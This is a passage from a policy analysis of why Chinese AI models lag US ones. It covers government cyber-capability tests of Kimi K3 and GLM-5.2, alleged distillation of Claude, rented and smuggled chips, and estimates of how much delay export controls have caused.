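Kimi K3 fits this pattern well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The Decoder suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying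 Claude's answers would collect few examples of them, while the testers had switched those blocks off.

GLM-5.2 fits it badly, because CAISI found that its hacking skills matched those of a Claude model from February 2026, only four months earlier, which puts them closer to the frontier than its overall abilities. K3's weakness could also come from Moonshot concentrating on popular benchmarks, none of which involve hacking. In May, before either model came out, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

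Distillation certainly happens. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it had an interest in publicising this. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which is hardly enough to explain a model as good as V4. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody outside these companies can estimate well by how much. It also weakens the controls, and chip rules can't fix that.

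### Chips the controls didn't stop

Rented and smuggled chips may make up about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. If these chips are what keeps Chinese models close to US ones, the main problem with the controls is that companies can get around them, and better enforcement would widen the gap. In that case, developers with access to such chips should also do better than those without.

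Some evidence supports this. Leading Chinese developers still prefer American chips for training, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascend chips in 2025 shows why. GLM-5 and LongCat-2.0 are evidence against it, provided their makers really used only Chinese chips. Leaks also matter less for training a single model, which takes relatively few chips, than for running experiments and serving users. Closing the leaks would probably hurt Chinese developers' experiments and their capacity to serve users first, and their benchmark scores later.

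That effect will shrink if Huawei's chips serve more of the users. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute whom 崔 interviewed, expects the shift to Huawei's chips to free high-end chips for developing new models. Beijing wanted the same division of labour when it let companies import H200s for training only.

### Causes that have nothing to do with chips

China was behind before the controls began. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, and no Chinese company had a model close to it. American developers also had more money, more paying customers and several more years of experience training large language models.

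Europe is a useful comparison because its companies can buy any chip they can afford. Epoch AI gives Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, a score of 134.9, slightly below the DeepSeek-V3 update from that March and well below R1. *JFinBench* likewise ranks the October version of V4.1 Flash above Mistral Large 4. Unrestricted access to chips evidently isn't enough to put a region at the frontier. This doesn't show that chips are unimportant in China, because China has more AI researchers than Europe and larger internet companies to pay for them.

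Chip supply alone doesn't determine how American companies rank either. scaling01 found that Google's models trailed the best Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, though Google owns more compute than all of China's AI companies combined.

### Estimating the controls' share of the gap

The lag formula can be used to estimate roughly how much delay the controls could have caused. They may have cut the compute in China by up to half. If training budgets also halved, the delay would be one halving time, which is about three months at the rate DeepSeek achieved against GPT-5. The older estimate of the halving time, eight months, would account for the whole gap, but it also predicts a lag far longer than the real one, so three months seems more realistic. That would still be a large part of a gap of four to eight months. The three-month figure is a guess based on several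 other guesses, and it leaves out any good ideas that Chinese teams lacked the chips to test.

No study has yet isolated the controls' effect on the gap. The controls covered every company in China on the same day, so there are no unaffected Chinese developers to compare with. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first rules, so it can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking before then. The US government has changed the rules nearly every year since, while American spending on AI has multiplied.

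Researchers could instead compare Chinese developers with each other. BIS put Zhipu, but not Moonshot, on the Entity List in January 2025, and in April 2026 their best models were within two points of each other on Epoch AI's index. This suggests the listing added little to the effect of the general chip controls, though two companies are far too few to be sure.

A better opportunity comes on 17 February 2027, when large data centres abroad must have licences to keep serving Chinese companies. Some developers rely heavily on rented chips and others hardly use them. If researchers knew how much compute each developer rented before the rule took effect, they could see whether the heavy renters fell behind the others on tests that nobody can train for. They would have to account for any licences BIS grants. They would also have to account for companies that lose rented chips and then outbid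 rivals for Huawei's, which would spread the harm to both groups and make the rule's effect look smaller than it was. Prices and response times would also be worth recording, because they should change within weeks, while a weaker model might take a year to appear.
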